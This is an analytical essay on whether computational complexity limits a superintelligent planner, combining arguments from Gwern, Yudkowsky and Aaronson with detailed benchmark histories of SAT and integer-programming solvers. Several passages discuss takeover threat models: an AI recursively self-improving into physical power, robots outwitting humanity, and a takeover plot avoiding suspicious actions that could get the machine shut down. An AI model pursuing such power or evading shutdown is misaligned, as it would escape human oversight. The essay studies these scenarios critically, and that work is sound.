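Small advantages can also accumulate. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2,882, with the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo, rated 3,358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game. Treating that as its chance of winning each game, Gwern calculates that Komodo would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

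But 94 per cent was already a sizeable advantage. A player who wins 55 per cent of games wins a five-game match only 59 per cent of the time, and needs a match of about a thousand games to be almost certain of winning. A small advantage is therefore more reliable for a courier, who can use it on thousands of delivery rounds a year, than for a general, who may get only one chance.

Reliability in long plans is a better example of a small difference that matters. If a planner makes a fatal mistake in 2 per cent of its steps, it completes 13 per cent of hundred-step plans. Halving the error rate raises this to 37 per cent. Because errors compound, long plans are hard to learn, but a slightly better planner is also much more valuable, at least where a single mistake ruins the plan.

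Gwern's broadest example is the brain. Humans have 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans took over the planet. It is less clear how much of that success came from a better brain, because humans also have language and can build on what earlier generations learned.

### Yudkowsky's question about returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised this difficulty in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report that tried to make the dispute more precise. He asks how much more capable an AI becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself, and he expects the gains to be large enough for runaway self-improvement.

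The opposing view, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle", is based on the size of search spaces. If they grow exponentially, the return on w units of work may be only log(w). A million units of work would then yield about 14 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 14 would add roughly 0.00001.

Yudkowsky answers with chess, which gives some support to both sides. A fixed program's rating rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, much as the fizzle predicts. But the programs improved too. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. If the ratings are comparable, Rybka would score about 95 per cent against Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power, though the comparison is rough because the two programs earned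 their ratings against different opponents. A forecast based on hardware alone would have missed this improvement. Yudkowsky adds that chess programmers put far less effort into their programs than Intel put into making chips faster.

He doesn't claim that everything behaves like chess software. One of his counterexamples is science, where the number of papers grows exponentially but he suspects that real progress per year has stayed roughly constant. He wants a model of causes rather than a favourite trend, for example a model of how chess programs improve with computing power and engineers' hours. He then wants each side to write down its growth curves and say which ones the historical record rules out. This is a fair standard, which Naam's exponent doesn't meet.

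In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI makes major gains through better computer science, using machines it already has or can rent, and keeps reinvesting those gains until it is far ahead of people. It then turns this ability into physical power, perhaps by predicting how proteins fold and designing molecular factories. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for natural proteins, but no molecular factories have followed. This suggests that solving the computational problem may be the easier part, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had in mind a general AI that could exploit the answer itself.

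Some of the data he wanted arrived the same year. According to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, the institute collected records on SAT, integer programming, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation and machine learning to help answer his question. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that many of these fields had improved quickly, usually in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve, with algorithms contributing at least half as much as hardware. These findings count against the fizzle as a general law, but they don't measure the return on research, which also depends on how much research went in.

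### What the view has to assume

Gwern is right that any one of the objections is enough to defeat the argument for a ceiling, because that argument needs all of its steps. But a bad argument for a ceiling is not evidence that there isn't one, and Gwern draws the more modest conclusion that complexity classes show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. An optimist needs three further assumptions to conclude from the history of solvers that hardness won't hold back a superintelligent planner.

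The most basic assumption is that real planning problems resemble the benchmarks that solvers handle well. Many SAT benchmarks come from industry, but a person has already turned each one into a formula, and Fichte and colleagues stress how much skill this takes. Two formulas for the same problem can differ greatly in difficulty, and sometimes adding variables makes the search faster. In Rintanen's satellite problem, the program also had a complete list of possible actions, which companies and governments don't get.

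This view also depends on the gains continuing. Grace's smooth curves are encouraging, but they don't cover all of optimization, and AI Impacts, a research group that summarizes her data, notes that progress on some other optimization problems was less consistent. A slowdown can also be badly misleading. In the same summary, several kinds of machine learning show steeply diminishing gains in accuracy up to 2013, after which the field sped up. A similar surprise is impossible on problems where the remaining room for improvement is already a fraction of a per cent.

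Finally, the gains have to go to the smarter agent rather than to everyone who runs the software. The history of SAT suggests that they go to everyone. In 2005 a short, readable, free solver called MiniSat outperformed its competitors, and researchers have built on its code ever since. If a courier and its rivals all download the same solver, competition will pass most of the savings on to their customers. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* similarly argues that a self-improving AI pulls steadily ahead only if improving itself is the fastest way to make progress. Otherwise it does better to adopt what others discover, and they can do the same.

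Developers can keep their best systems to themselves. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI had not released the model that proved the closest-vector theorem when it announced the result. Yudkowsky's case for a decisive lead depends on speed as well as secrecy. He points out that an investment returning 0.1 per cent an hour is far better than one that grows 100-fold in a year, if the returns can be reinvested. Compounded over a year, the hourly returns would multiply the investment more than 6,000 times. He accepts that improvements to an AI's code must run out eventually. How far ahead the AI gets before then depends on how quickly others can copy it. If it improves by 0.1 per cent an hour and others are always two weeks behind, its lead never exceeds about 40 per cent.

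## The view that only performance relative to humans matters

Adams and Gwern disagree about how much computational hardness would limit a superintelligence. Other writers think this hardly matters, because hardness limits people just as much. In *P ?= NP*, a survey for scientists and engineers, Aaronson (2017) points out that P ≠ NP would limit every classical digital computer and plausibly the human brain as well, so it implies nothing about the difference between them. He argues that robots trying to defeat humanity would only need to be smarter than us, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that a billion years of evolution gave us. They wouldn't need to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. A reader of Gwern's essay made a similar point, that humans would be "as dumb as rocks" if solving NP-complete problems quickly were the mark of intelligence.

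Two solvers can be stopped by the same hard problems and still differ enormously on easier ones. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors of 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number. Finding them had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays. A laptop finds them in a fraction of a second, yet nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the 617-digit numbers that protect much internet traffic. Factoring gets steeply harder for both as the numbers get longer, but the laptop is many millions of times faster than Cole was.

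Aaronson adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one. Even a practical algorithm for NP problems would find only solutions that a program can quickly check. It could find a timetable that obeys the rules, but to find a symphony as good as Mozart's, somebody would first need a program that recognizes one. And if the algorithm were public, people could run it too, so better search would no longer give machines much of an advantage.

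Aaronson's blog post *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* describes how people manage with imperfect heuristics. Often they need only a better solution than their competitors have, not the best one. They abandon most lines of thought that would end in a hopeless search, usually without noticing. Mathematicians mostly work on questions that connect to theories they already understand, and these questions are answerable surprisingly often. Aaronson expects that robots won't have a general method for mathematical discovery either, even after they overtake us.

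This shows that P ≠ NP is compatible with superhuman machines. Aaronson's remark includes no estimate of how much better than humans' their heuristics could be.

### Two meanings of "intractable"

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 LessWrong post, goes further than Aaronson. Its first claim is that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or people can do. Much like Gwern, it argues that the theorems concern whole classes of problems, while an agent only ever faces particular instances.

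This is true in one sense. For any single instance, there is a program that simply prints the answer, so no theorem about growth rates can show that the instance is hard. But there is also a program that prints any given password, and that doesn't help a thief who doesn't have the program. The post's author concedes in the comments that even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some ciphers, but doubts that they would protect anyone, since a machine that could take apart the owner and the computer wouldn't need the password.

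One commenter objected that the world is chaotic and "incomputable" because, for example, nobody can know how people will react to a plan. The author answered that incomputability has a precise technical meaning, and that anyone who uses the word has to show how that meaning applies to the plan in question. In the author's experience, people who call a task intractable skip this step. They cite a proof that some general modelling problem is NP-hard and conclude that no machine could build nanotechnology, although nobody has shown that building it requires solving the general problem.

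The commenter then offered another definition, in which a task is intractable if simulating it takes much more effort than trying it out. This definition is unrelated to NP-hardness but more useful for planning, and it brings the objection close to Barak and Edelman's. A planner that can't simulate events has to experiment, which takes time and may attract attention. The commenter noted that in a plot to take over the world, one action that arouses suspicion could get the machine shut down.

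The author accepted that a superintelligence might need experiments but expected it to need far fewer than people do. Machine learning already reduces the number of experiments in drug and materials research. Engineers designed combustion engines and processors with far less trial and error than evolution would have needed. Someone who didn't know this was possible might have guessed that nobody could design a modern processor. These examples make a large reduction plausible, but not for experiments on governments or markets, because nobody can repeat those experiments at will.

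The commenter couldn't see how a superintelligence would avoid the hardness of allocating resources optimally, except by accepting a worse allocation. If the aim is to outperform people, a worse allocation is enough, because people's allocations aren't optimal either. Another LessWrong essay is *Many common problems are NP hard and why that matters for AI*. Its author mostly agreed with Gwern and wrote in a comment that complexity is only "a soft limit in some circumstances", although the essay's title suggests the opposite view.

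### How far above people a planner can get

Adams observes in his essay for Pebblebed that computer science has no concept of "intelligence" that anyone could prove theorems about, and he proposes to reason about hardness instead. But hardness is a property of problems, so it can't measure how far one agent outperforms another, which is what most people want to know about superintelligence. On the relative view, we should therefore ask how far a planner can surpass the best humans with the best tools, instead of whether a problem can be solved.

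Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, puts a similar question first. Sotala was responding partly to Lawrence's argument that uncertainty accumulates so quickly in forecasts that it places a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but denies that their existence shows humans are anywhere near them.

If only performance relative to humans matters, a problem's difficulty can give a machine more room to outperform them. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. If two thieves have to guess a random forty-digit code, the cleverer one has no advantage because both will almost certainly fail. Chess lies between these extremes. Nobody has worked out perfect play, so a program can beat the world champion without playing perfectly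 itself. Gwern notes that chess and Go have the same kind of computational difficulty that was supposed to put some work beyond the reach of computers.

The same speedup can look trivial or overwhelming depending on how we measure its effect. If each doubling of a chess program's speed adds 60 rating points, a 1,000-fold speedup adds about 600, enough for an expected score of 97 per cent against the slower version. If a program takes 2^n steps to solve a problem with n variables, the same speedup lets it handle only ten more variables in the same time. Outperforming rivals matters less for couriers than for chess players, because most customers pay to have a parcel delivered and don't care which courier took the shorter route.

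For the courier, the best measure is how much the rival's routes could be shortened. That may be only 1 per cent if the rival's human dispatchers use a free solver. If they plan by hand and their routes are 10 per cent longer than necessary, a machine could shorten them by up to 9 per cent. The routing problem is equally hard in both cases, but the machine's possible lead depends on its rivals' tools. It therefore matters that Barak and Edelman compare a superhuman planner with humans aided by AI.

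Forecasting is harder to judge because nobody knows what a perfect forecaster would achieve. Sotala describes Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded from this that the task was impossible. Tetlock's later forecasting tournament found people he called superforecasters, who outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified data despite having no special expertise on most of the questions.

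The tournament used Brier scores, a measure of error on which 0 is perfect and always answering "50 per cent" earns 0.5. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants scored 0.37. A forecaster would get these scores by giving the actual outcome of every question a probability of 65 or 57 per cent, respectively. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score was 0.07, equivalent to about 81 per cent, though scores from different years aren't strictly comparable because some sets of questions are easier than others. Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

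So the experts' failure was poor evidence that nobody could do better. Still, the tournament's questions were mostly about the coming months, while Kahneman and Klein were writing about the course of history over decades. Superforecasters are also people, so their success shows that people could forecast better than the typical expert, but not that a machine could do much better than superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a machine could.

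For some achievements, we can't guess how much room for improvement is left. In a comment on *Three updates*, Aaronson asks how much better mathematics than Gauss's, or music than Mozart's, exists among all strings of a million bits. A million bits is enough for about 20,000 words of plain text, and nobody has a way to search more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities. In his survey, Aaronson also warns against concluding from everyday experience that good enough solutions are nearly always available, because people don't attempt searches they believe are hopeless, such as one for a 10-megabyte program that could reproduce most of Wikipedia's content. Comparing machines with people on tasks people already do may therefore understate the machines' lead on tasks people never try.

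### Whether solver research is the right comparison

Anyone who uses the history of solvers as evidence about superintelligence assumes that solver research resembles the work that matters. A participant challenged this assumption in an online question session with Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, who was trying to forecast when AI would transform the economy. In *AMA*, Cotra (2021) explained that she extrapolated past algorithmic progress from two sources, one of which was Grace's report.

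On 3 February 2021 a participant, MaxRa, replied that Grace's fields seemed "only weakly analogous" to work on general thinking. MaxRa thought that in fields like SAT and scheduling, hundreds of specialists study one narrow problem in great depth to produce slightly better solutions. Progress on general thinking, in MaxRa's view, depends more on creative pioneers who find a new way to frame the problem, and what they build may be fairly simple. MaxRa proposed looking at younger fields within computer science, or asking practitioners how much recent breakthroughs had surprised them. Another participant, abergal, mentioned a working paper by Sherry and colleagues that covers many more fields. That paper helps address the concern that Grace studied too few fields, but not the concern that all of them are too narrow.

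MaxRa overstates the contrast. Learning from dead ends was a new idea that transformed SAT solving, and MiniSat was a short program. Shortly before, Cotra had also asked whether a trend drawn from the past already includes occasional breakthroughs.

A stronger reason to doubt the comparison is that solvers probably improve faster than planning in general. Sotala reproduces a list of professions in which experts perform well, such as weather forecasting and chess, and professions in which they perform badly, such as stockbroking and intelligence analysis. The main difference is feedback, since weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out. Solver researchers get unusually good feedback because they can run a new version on a thousand old instances overnight and see whether it is faster, which nobody can do with a new approach to foreign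 policy.

The objection is strongest when solvers are used to predict how fast AI research will advance, and weaker when they are used to judge how well machines can schedule and route, since those are the tasks solvers perform. A general planner would also have to decide what to schedule and why, which solver researchers mostly leave to their users.

### Where the three views part

Adams, Gwern and Aaronson could agree on every theorem in complexity theory and expect very different things from a superintelligent planner, because they could still disagree about facts such as these.

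| Disputed point | Favours a ceiling | Favours getting past hardness | Matters for the lead over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the speedups | Mostly faster computers | Mostly better algorithms | Whether people can use the same software |
| Structure in real problems | Little that a program can use | A great deal | Who finds it first |
| Typical instances | Often hard | Mostly easy | How many are neither easy for everyone nor hopeless |
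| The last few per cent | Worth little | Can decide who wins | How far people's plans fall short |
| Returns to further research | Shrinking quickly | Steady or growing | How soon rivals copy the results |
| Uncertain settings | Better plans soon go wrong | Planners adapt or control events | How close people are to the limits of foresight |

An instance has structure if it contains something a program can exploit, like the roster whose rules each mentioned only two people. Whether typical instances are easy depends on how often such structure occurs, which can change with what the planner asks for. Aaronson notes that real-life problems often have symmetries that make them easy, but that asking for the very best solution tends to lead to the hard ones. For example, a dispatcher who wants a good route may never face the difficulty of proving that no shorter route exists.

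The answers also don't have to favour the same side. Someone might believe that better algorithms produced most of the speedups and that real problems have a lot of structure, but still expect a small lead because people run the same solvers and the last few per cent are worth little. Someone else might think that research on routing is nearly finished but research on diplomacy has barely begun.

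Benchmarks and theorems can help with all of these disputes except the one about uncertain settings, because solvers work on problems that somebody has already stated. According to Nautilus' *What question will you be remembered for*, Aaronson once tried to pose one question that touched on both superintelligent AI and the "eternal nerd's conundrum", that right answers to clearly stated questions achieve so little in the world. People often fail to act on a good plan because they don't trust it or because they would lose their jobs. A machine's better plans would meet the same resistance, and no solver benchmark measures whether the machine would be better than people at overcoming it.

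## How much faster solvers have become and how much is due to algorithms

Between about 2001 and 2020, the best software for integer programs became about 50 times faster on the same computer, and computers became about 20 times faster at running it. Those averages suggest that algorithms contributed more than hardware, but they cover only the minority of test instances that the old software could solve within a day. Nobody can measure a speedup for the rest, because the old software never finished.

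Published speedups for optimization software range from about twofold to 43-million-fold. Some of that range comes from differences in the software and the period studied. Much of the rest comes from which problem instances researchers kept, how long they let the programs run, and how they counted failures.

### Linear programs and the 43-million-fold claim

The largest well-known estimate of the speedup comes from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, and a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers made it famous. In his example, a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and software of 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is about 43 million times faster. He attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and roughly 43,000 to better algorithms.

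Grace lists this as an account of a single production-planning problem. The 82-year starting time must be an estimate, since nobody ran the model for that long. The model was also a linear program, in which every variable may be fractional, and theorists have known since 1979 how to solve linear programs in polynomial time. The figure is therefore weak evidence about overcoming NP-hardness, although people often cite it for that purpose.

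Robert Bixby, who created the commercial solver CPLEX, tested many linear programs instead of one. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) summarizes his results. Bixby found that from 1987 to 2001, machines became about 1,000 times faster and algorithms another 1,000 times faster, for a total speedup of about a million. A model that once took a year to solve took less than 30 seconds by 2001. Over a similar period, Grötschel's model gained about as much from hardware as the programs Bixby tested, but about 43 times as much from algorithms.

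The speedups behind Bixby's averages also varied a lot, and companies with small models would have noticed little improvement. Between 1997 and 2001, the average speedup over 677 linear programs was 2.3, but for models with more than 500,000 rows it was over 20.

Progress on linear programs then slowed. Koch and colleagues found that software improved only about ninefold between 2001 and 2020, or 12 per cent a year. A 1,000-fold improvement over the fourteen years before 2001 would be 64 per cent a year. The two studies used different instances, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Koch and colleagues also say that theoretical progress on linear programs has been quite limited. But solvers can now handle much larger models, partly because 64-bit computers can use more memory. In 2009, CPLEX took 139 days to solve one model with 29 million variables. By about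 2021, newer software on a machine with 88 cores solved it in 16.5 hours.

### Integer programs

Integer programs are NP-hard, so their history bears more directly on the argument about planners. The main studies report these averages for software alone.

| Study | Solvers compared | Instances | Average speedup | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby and colleagues | CPLEX 5.0 (1997) and 8.0 (2002) | 758 | 12 | 64% |
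| Lodi | CPLEX 1.2 (1991) and 11.0 (2007) | 1,734 | 67.9 | 30% |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | CPLEX 8.0 (2002) and 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 | 4.7 | 17% |
| Koch and colleagues | Best available around 2001 and in 2020 | 105 | 50 | 22% |

These are geometric means, which prevent a few huge speedups from dominating the result. Speedups of 1, 10 and 1,000 have an ordinary average of 337 but a geometric mean of about 22.

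Two of the studies found much larger gains on hard instances. Bixby and colleagues found an average 528-fold speedup on instances that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Achterberg and Wunderling found speedups of up to 78.6-fold on instances that were challenging for version 8.0. In Lodi's test of 1,852 instances on the same hardware, the 1991 version solved 15.0 per cent within 30,000 seconds and the 2007 version solved 67.1 per cent.

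Koch and colleagues compared old and new solvers from several companies, using the time of the fastest solver in each generation for each instance. This is known as the virtual best solver. It is slightly unrealistic, since a user can't know in advance which solver will be fastest, but it measures progress across the field rather than in one product. They ran both generations on the same modern computer. To measure hardware separately, they ran unchanged old software on that computer and on a Pentium III of the kind sold around 2000. The newer machine was about 20 times faster on average, though the factor ranged from about 15 to more than 45 on individual instances and fell by half when other programs kept the processor busy.

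Multiplying the averages gives a total speedup of about 1,000, enough to cut a quarter of an hour to less than a second. Some of the 50-fold "algorithmic" gain is due to extra processor cores, because the old solvers could use only one core for integer programs and the new ones could use up to eight. But programmers had to redesign the algorithms to use the extra cores, so it is reasonable to give software some of the credit.

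Speedups vary far more between individual instances than the averages suggest. Koch and colleagues ran nine instances with old software on the Pentium and new software on the modern machine, and the speedups ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 20, so the newer software contributed a factor of less than 2 at the low end and about 2,000 at the high end.

Solvers split an integer program into smaller subproblems, and the number they examine helps explain how long they take. On the instance with the largest speedup, the old solver examined 28,354 subproblems in 32 hours, while the new one examined only one and finished in less than three seconds. On another instance, the number fell only from 467,000 to 193,000, and the total speedup was 57-fold. The largest gains therefore came from examining fewer subproblems, a reduction that faster processors could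 not have produced.

The old solvers also failed on 149 of the 240 instances in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of integer programs, even with 24 hours each on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these instances and finished all but two within an hour. More time or a faster computer would probably not have helped the old solvers much, since across all the instances tested, they solved only 14 more in 24 hours than in two.

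Koch and colleagues describe how integer programs typically become easier to solve. At first nobody can solve a given program. Then a new algorithm usually makes it solvable. Software and hardware both reduce the solving time until the program is easy, and any further gains come mostly from hardware. But five programs from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved when the study appeared, despite considerable effort.

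### How a time limit changes the speedup

Suppose a new solver needs 100 seconds for each of ten instances. The old solver needs 1,000 seconds for three of them and can't solve the other seven within the time limit. The new solver is 10 times faster on those three. To include all ten in the comparison, researchers have to assign a time to the seven failures, and they usually use the time limit.

With a limit of one hour, each failure counts as a 36-fold speedup, and the geometric mean for all ten is about 25. With the same solvers and a limit of 24 hours, each failure counts as an 864-fold speedup, and the mean rises to about 227. If the researchers also penalize each failure by counting it as ten times the 24-hour limit, the mean is about 1,140.

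If the old solver fails on a share f of the instances, multiplying the time assigned to failures by c multiplies the average speedup by c^f. Koch and colleagues calculated this effect for real solvers on MIPLIB 2017.

| Time limit | Failures count as the limit | Failures count as 10 times the limit | Failures count as 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

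With a 24-hour limit, each tenfold increase in the penalty multiplies the speedup by about 4.9, which is what the formula gives if the old solvers fail on about 69 per cent of the instances. A penalty of 100,000 times the limit would give a speedup of roughly a million.

A solver that doesn't finish within 24 hours needs more than 24 hours, so 335 is a cautious average for that set of instances. The penalties in the table are more arbitrary because they have no such justification. They are useful for ranking solvers on the same instances, but a score that includes them isn't a measurement of speed. The annual SAT competition uses a penalty of twice the time limit, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*.

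If unfinished runs carry no penalty, a short time limit can hide progress. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, a new solver that takes 10 seconds can't show a speedup above 1,000, however long the old solver would have needed. Achterberg and Wunderling's average speedup of 4.7 is an underestimate for this reason. They stopped each run after 10,000 seconds, which left 732 instances unsolved by the old version and 87 by the new one.

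The way speedup is measured can matter even more than the time limit. Lodi found a 67.9-fold speedup between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX. Drawing on Bixby's tests of the same range of versions, also on 1,852 instances, Grace reports that speed roughly doubled every year, which over sixteen years would be about 65,000-fold. Bixby measured the speedup from each version to the next and multiplied the results, which probably explains much of the difference. The time limit caps the whole speedup when the first and last versions are compared directly, but it caps only each step when the speedups between successive versions are multiplied, and the instances that count can change from one step to the next.

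Koch and colleagues recommend separating the 50-fold speedup on instances that both generations of solvers can solve from the 62 per cent of instances that only the new generation can solve. The speedup is also a selective average, because it excludes the hardest instances, which the old software could not solve. The 62 per cent figure is more informative about superhuman planning, because a planner gains more from solving new problems than from solving the same ones sooner.

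### Old SAT solvers on new computers

To compare progress in hardware with progress in software, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three modern SAT solvers on a computer from 1999 and three old ones on a computer from 2019. They gave each solver 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
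|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Virtual best of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Virtual best of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

On average, the new solvers on the old computer solved 94 instances and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The virtual best solver for each combination solved 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware for SAT.

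The virtual best results also show why the progress can't be divided exactly between algorithms and hardware. The old software solved 87 instances on the old computer. Replacing only the computer added 37, as did replacing only the software. Replacing both added 111, which is 37 more than the two separate gains combined. Those 37 instances needed both new software and a new computer, so any division of the credit for them is a matter of convention.

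How much a solver gains from faster hardware depends on its design. On a computer twenty years newer, Grasp solved three more instances and siege solved 56 more. MapleSat, which won a major competition in 2019, was the best of the six solvers on the new computer but the weakest modern solver on the old one. Its developers had probably tuned it to recent processors, though Fichte and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the result. Programmers write algorithms for the machines they expect people to use, so running old solvers on new computers and new solvers on old ones puts both teams at a disadvantage.

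The choice of instances made a close result more likely. Fichte and colleagues rejected one early collection because Glucose solved nearly all its instances in under a second each, and they avoided recent competition instances partly because many were too large for the old computer. They settled on a set that was not too hard for the old solvers or too easy for the new ones. They warn that other instances might give a different result. They also had to leave out at least one successful old solver, BerkMin, because they couldn't get it to run on a modern system.

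### Whether SAT solving has had a breakthrough since 2003

For a project called the SAT Museum, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024) collected SAT solvers that had won competitions from 1992 to 2023 and tested them all on the same hardware and instances. They wrote almost 10,000 lines of corrections to get the old programs running. *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, which reports the project, answers Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who together created the solver Grasp and have each said that there had been no major performance breakthrough in nearly twenty years.

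The table shows how many instances some of these solvers solved within 5,000 seconds. The last column covers a large collection drawn from two decades of competitions.

| Solver | 2022 instances (of 400) | 2023 instances (of 400) | Collected instances (of 5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 77 | 62 | 2,142 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
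| Lingeling (2014) | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
| Maple (2019) | 245 | 203 | 3,703 |
| Kissat (2021) | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

The 2021 winner solved nearly four times as many of the 2022 instances as BerkMin and 1.5 times as many as MiniSat, which refutes any claim that solvers have stood still. Sakallah and Marques-Silva could reply that they were talking about breakthroughs. On the same instances, MiniSat solved 113 more than BerkMin, the largest increase in the table, and no later step added more than 40. Both sides can be right if many small improvements have added up to a large one. Steady improvement is the more useful finding for forecasting, because extrapolating from it doesn't require guessing when the next breakthrough will come.

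The size of the improvement depends on the instances. From 2008 to 2021, the number solved rose by 49 per cent on the 2022 instances but by only 31 per cent on the large collection, which contains many older instances that MiniSat could already solve. The effect of the instances is clearer still for Grasp, which beat zChaff on both computers in the time-leap experiment but solved less than half as many instances as Chaff on every set in the museum.

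The last two rows also changed places between the 2022 and 2023 instances. The 2023 winner solved 12 fewer of the 2022 instances than the 2021 winner, but 62 more of the 2023 instances. Competitors have to submit some of the instances themselves, and in 2023 several teams had added similar techniques for exploiting symmetry. Biere and colleagues suspect that these teams submitted instances on which the techniques worked well.

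### What 800 cores add

The SAT competition also shows how much current solvers gain from more computing power. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, gives the winners' results for July 2026. The best sequential solver, which uses one core, solved 276 instances with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. Mallob solved 300 with 32 cores and a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and a limit of 200 seconds.

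The most computation a solver could spend on an instance is the number of cores multiplied by the time limit. The two previous competitions allow a similar comparison. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) and *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) report how many instances were solved. The 2024 edition of SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gives the machine sizes for that year.

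| Year | Cores | Time limit (seconds) | Core-seconds per instance | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 306 |
| 2024 | 32 | 5,000 | 160,000 | 353 |
| 2024 | 800 | 1,000 | 800,000 | 356 |
| 2025 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 327 |
| 2025 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 337 |
| 2026 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 276 |
| 2026 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 300 |
| 2026 | 800 | 200 | 160,000 | 301 |

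In 2026, 6.4 times as much computation came with 24 more solved instances, and a further fivefold increase came with one more. In 2024, going from 32 to 800 cores added three solved instances. Extra cores mainly made solving faster, since Mallob with 800 cores matched its 32-core result in a fifth of the time. That speed is valuable to a company that needs an answer within minutes. According to Heule and colleagues, engineers at Amazon, which ran the parallel contests, asked for the shorter time limits because the old ones were too long for most of their applications. They added that shorter limits would leave the results mostly unchanged.

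These comparisons are meaningful only if the solvers faced the same instances. In March 2026 the organizers released a single script for compiling that year's benchmark set (SAT Competition, 2026), which suggests but doesn't prove that all the contests used the same set. The software is similar. The sequential winner combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a program that removes symmetries, and *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti et al., 2026) describes a system built from the same two programs.

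The solvers also differed in memory and proof requirements. The 2026 rules gave sequential solvers 32 gigabytes of memory and required a checkable proof whenever they declared a formula unsatisfiable. Solvers on the 32-core machines had 256 gigabytes and had to show a solution when one existed, but didn't have to prove that a formula was unsatisfiable. Some of the 24 extra instances may have been solved because of the additional memory or the lack of a proof requirement, so the extra cores may account for even fewer than 24.

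The totals from different years aren't comparable, because the organizers choose new instances every year and part of their job is to find ones that are hard for current solvers. The sequential winner solved 327 instances in 2025 and 276 in 2026, even though solvers didn't get worse.

The small effect of extra computation agrees with what Koch and colleagues found for integer programs. They note that better algorithms often reduce the number of subproblems, while extra cores mainly let a solver work on more subproblems at once. If an instance needs only one subproblem, most of the cores are idle. A planner with a thousand times more hardware but no better algorithms would therefore gain much less than the thousandfold increase suggests, at least on problems like these.

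### Other algorithms

Solver progress might be unusual. Grace looked at several other fields and found that measured progress depended heavily on how the evidence was collected. Among SAT instances that appeared in two successive competitions between 2007 and 2011, she found that the best solving time fell by an average of 19 per cent a year. It fell by 9 per cent a year for instances that had taken less than a second and by 24 per cent for those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

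Marques-Silva compiled a list of instances to illustrate how much faster SAT solving had become. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 180,000-fold speedup, though it is unclear from the list how much of that was due to hardware. Every solver failed on another instance from the same list. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than examples that somebody chose after seeing the results.

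The same caution applies to her most dramatic example outside optimization, which comes from a report arguing for large scientific simulations. The report stated that between 1970 and 1995 computers became 1,000 times faster, while better algorithms made simulations of certain magnetic materials another ten million times faster. It was written to win funding for such work, which was a reason to pick a success. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing time spent on each record also grew about ten-thousandfold, so it is hard to isolate the contribution of algorithms.

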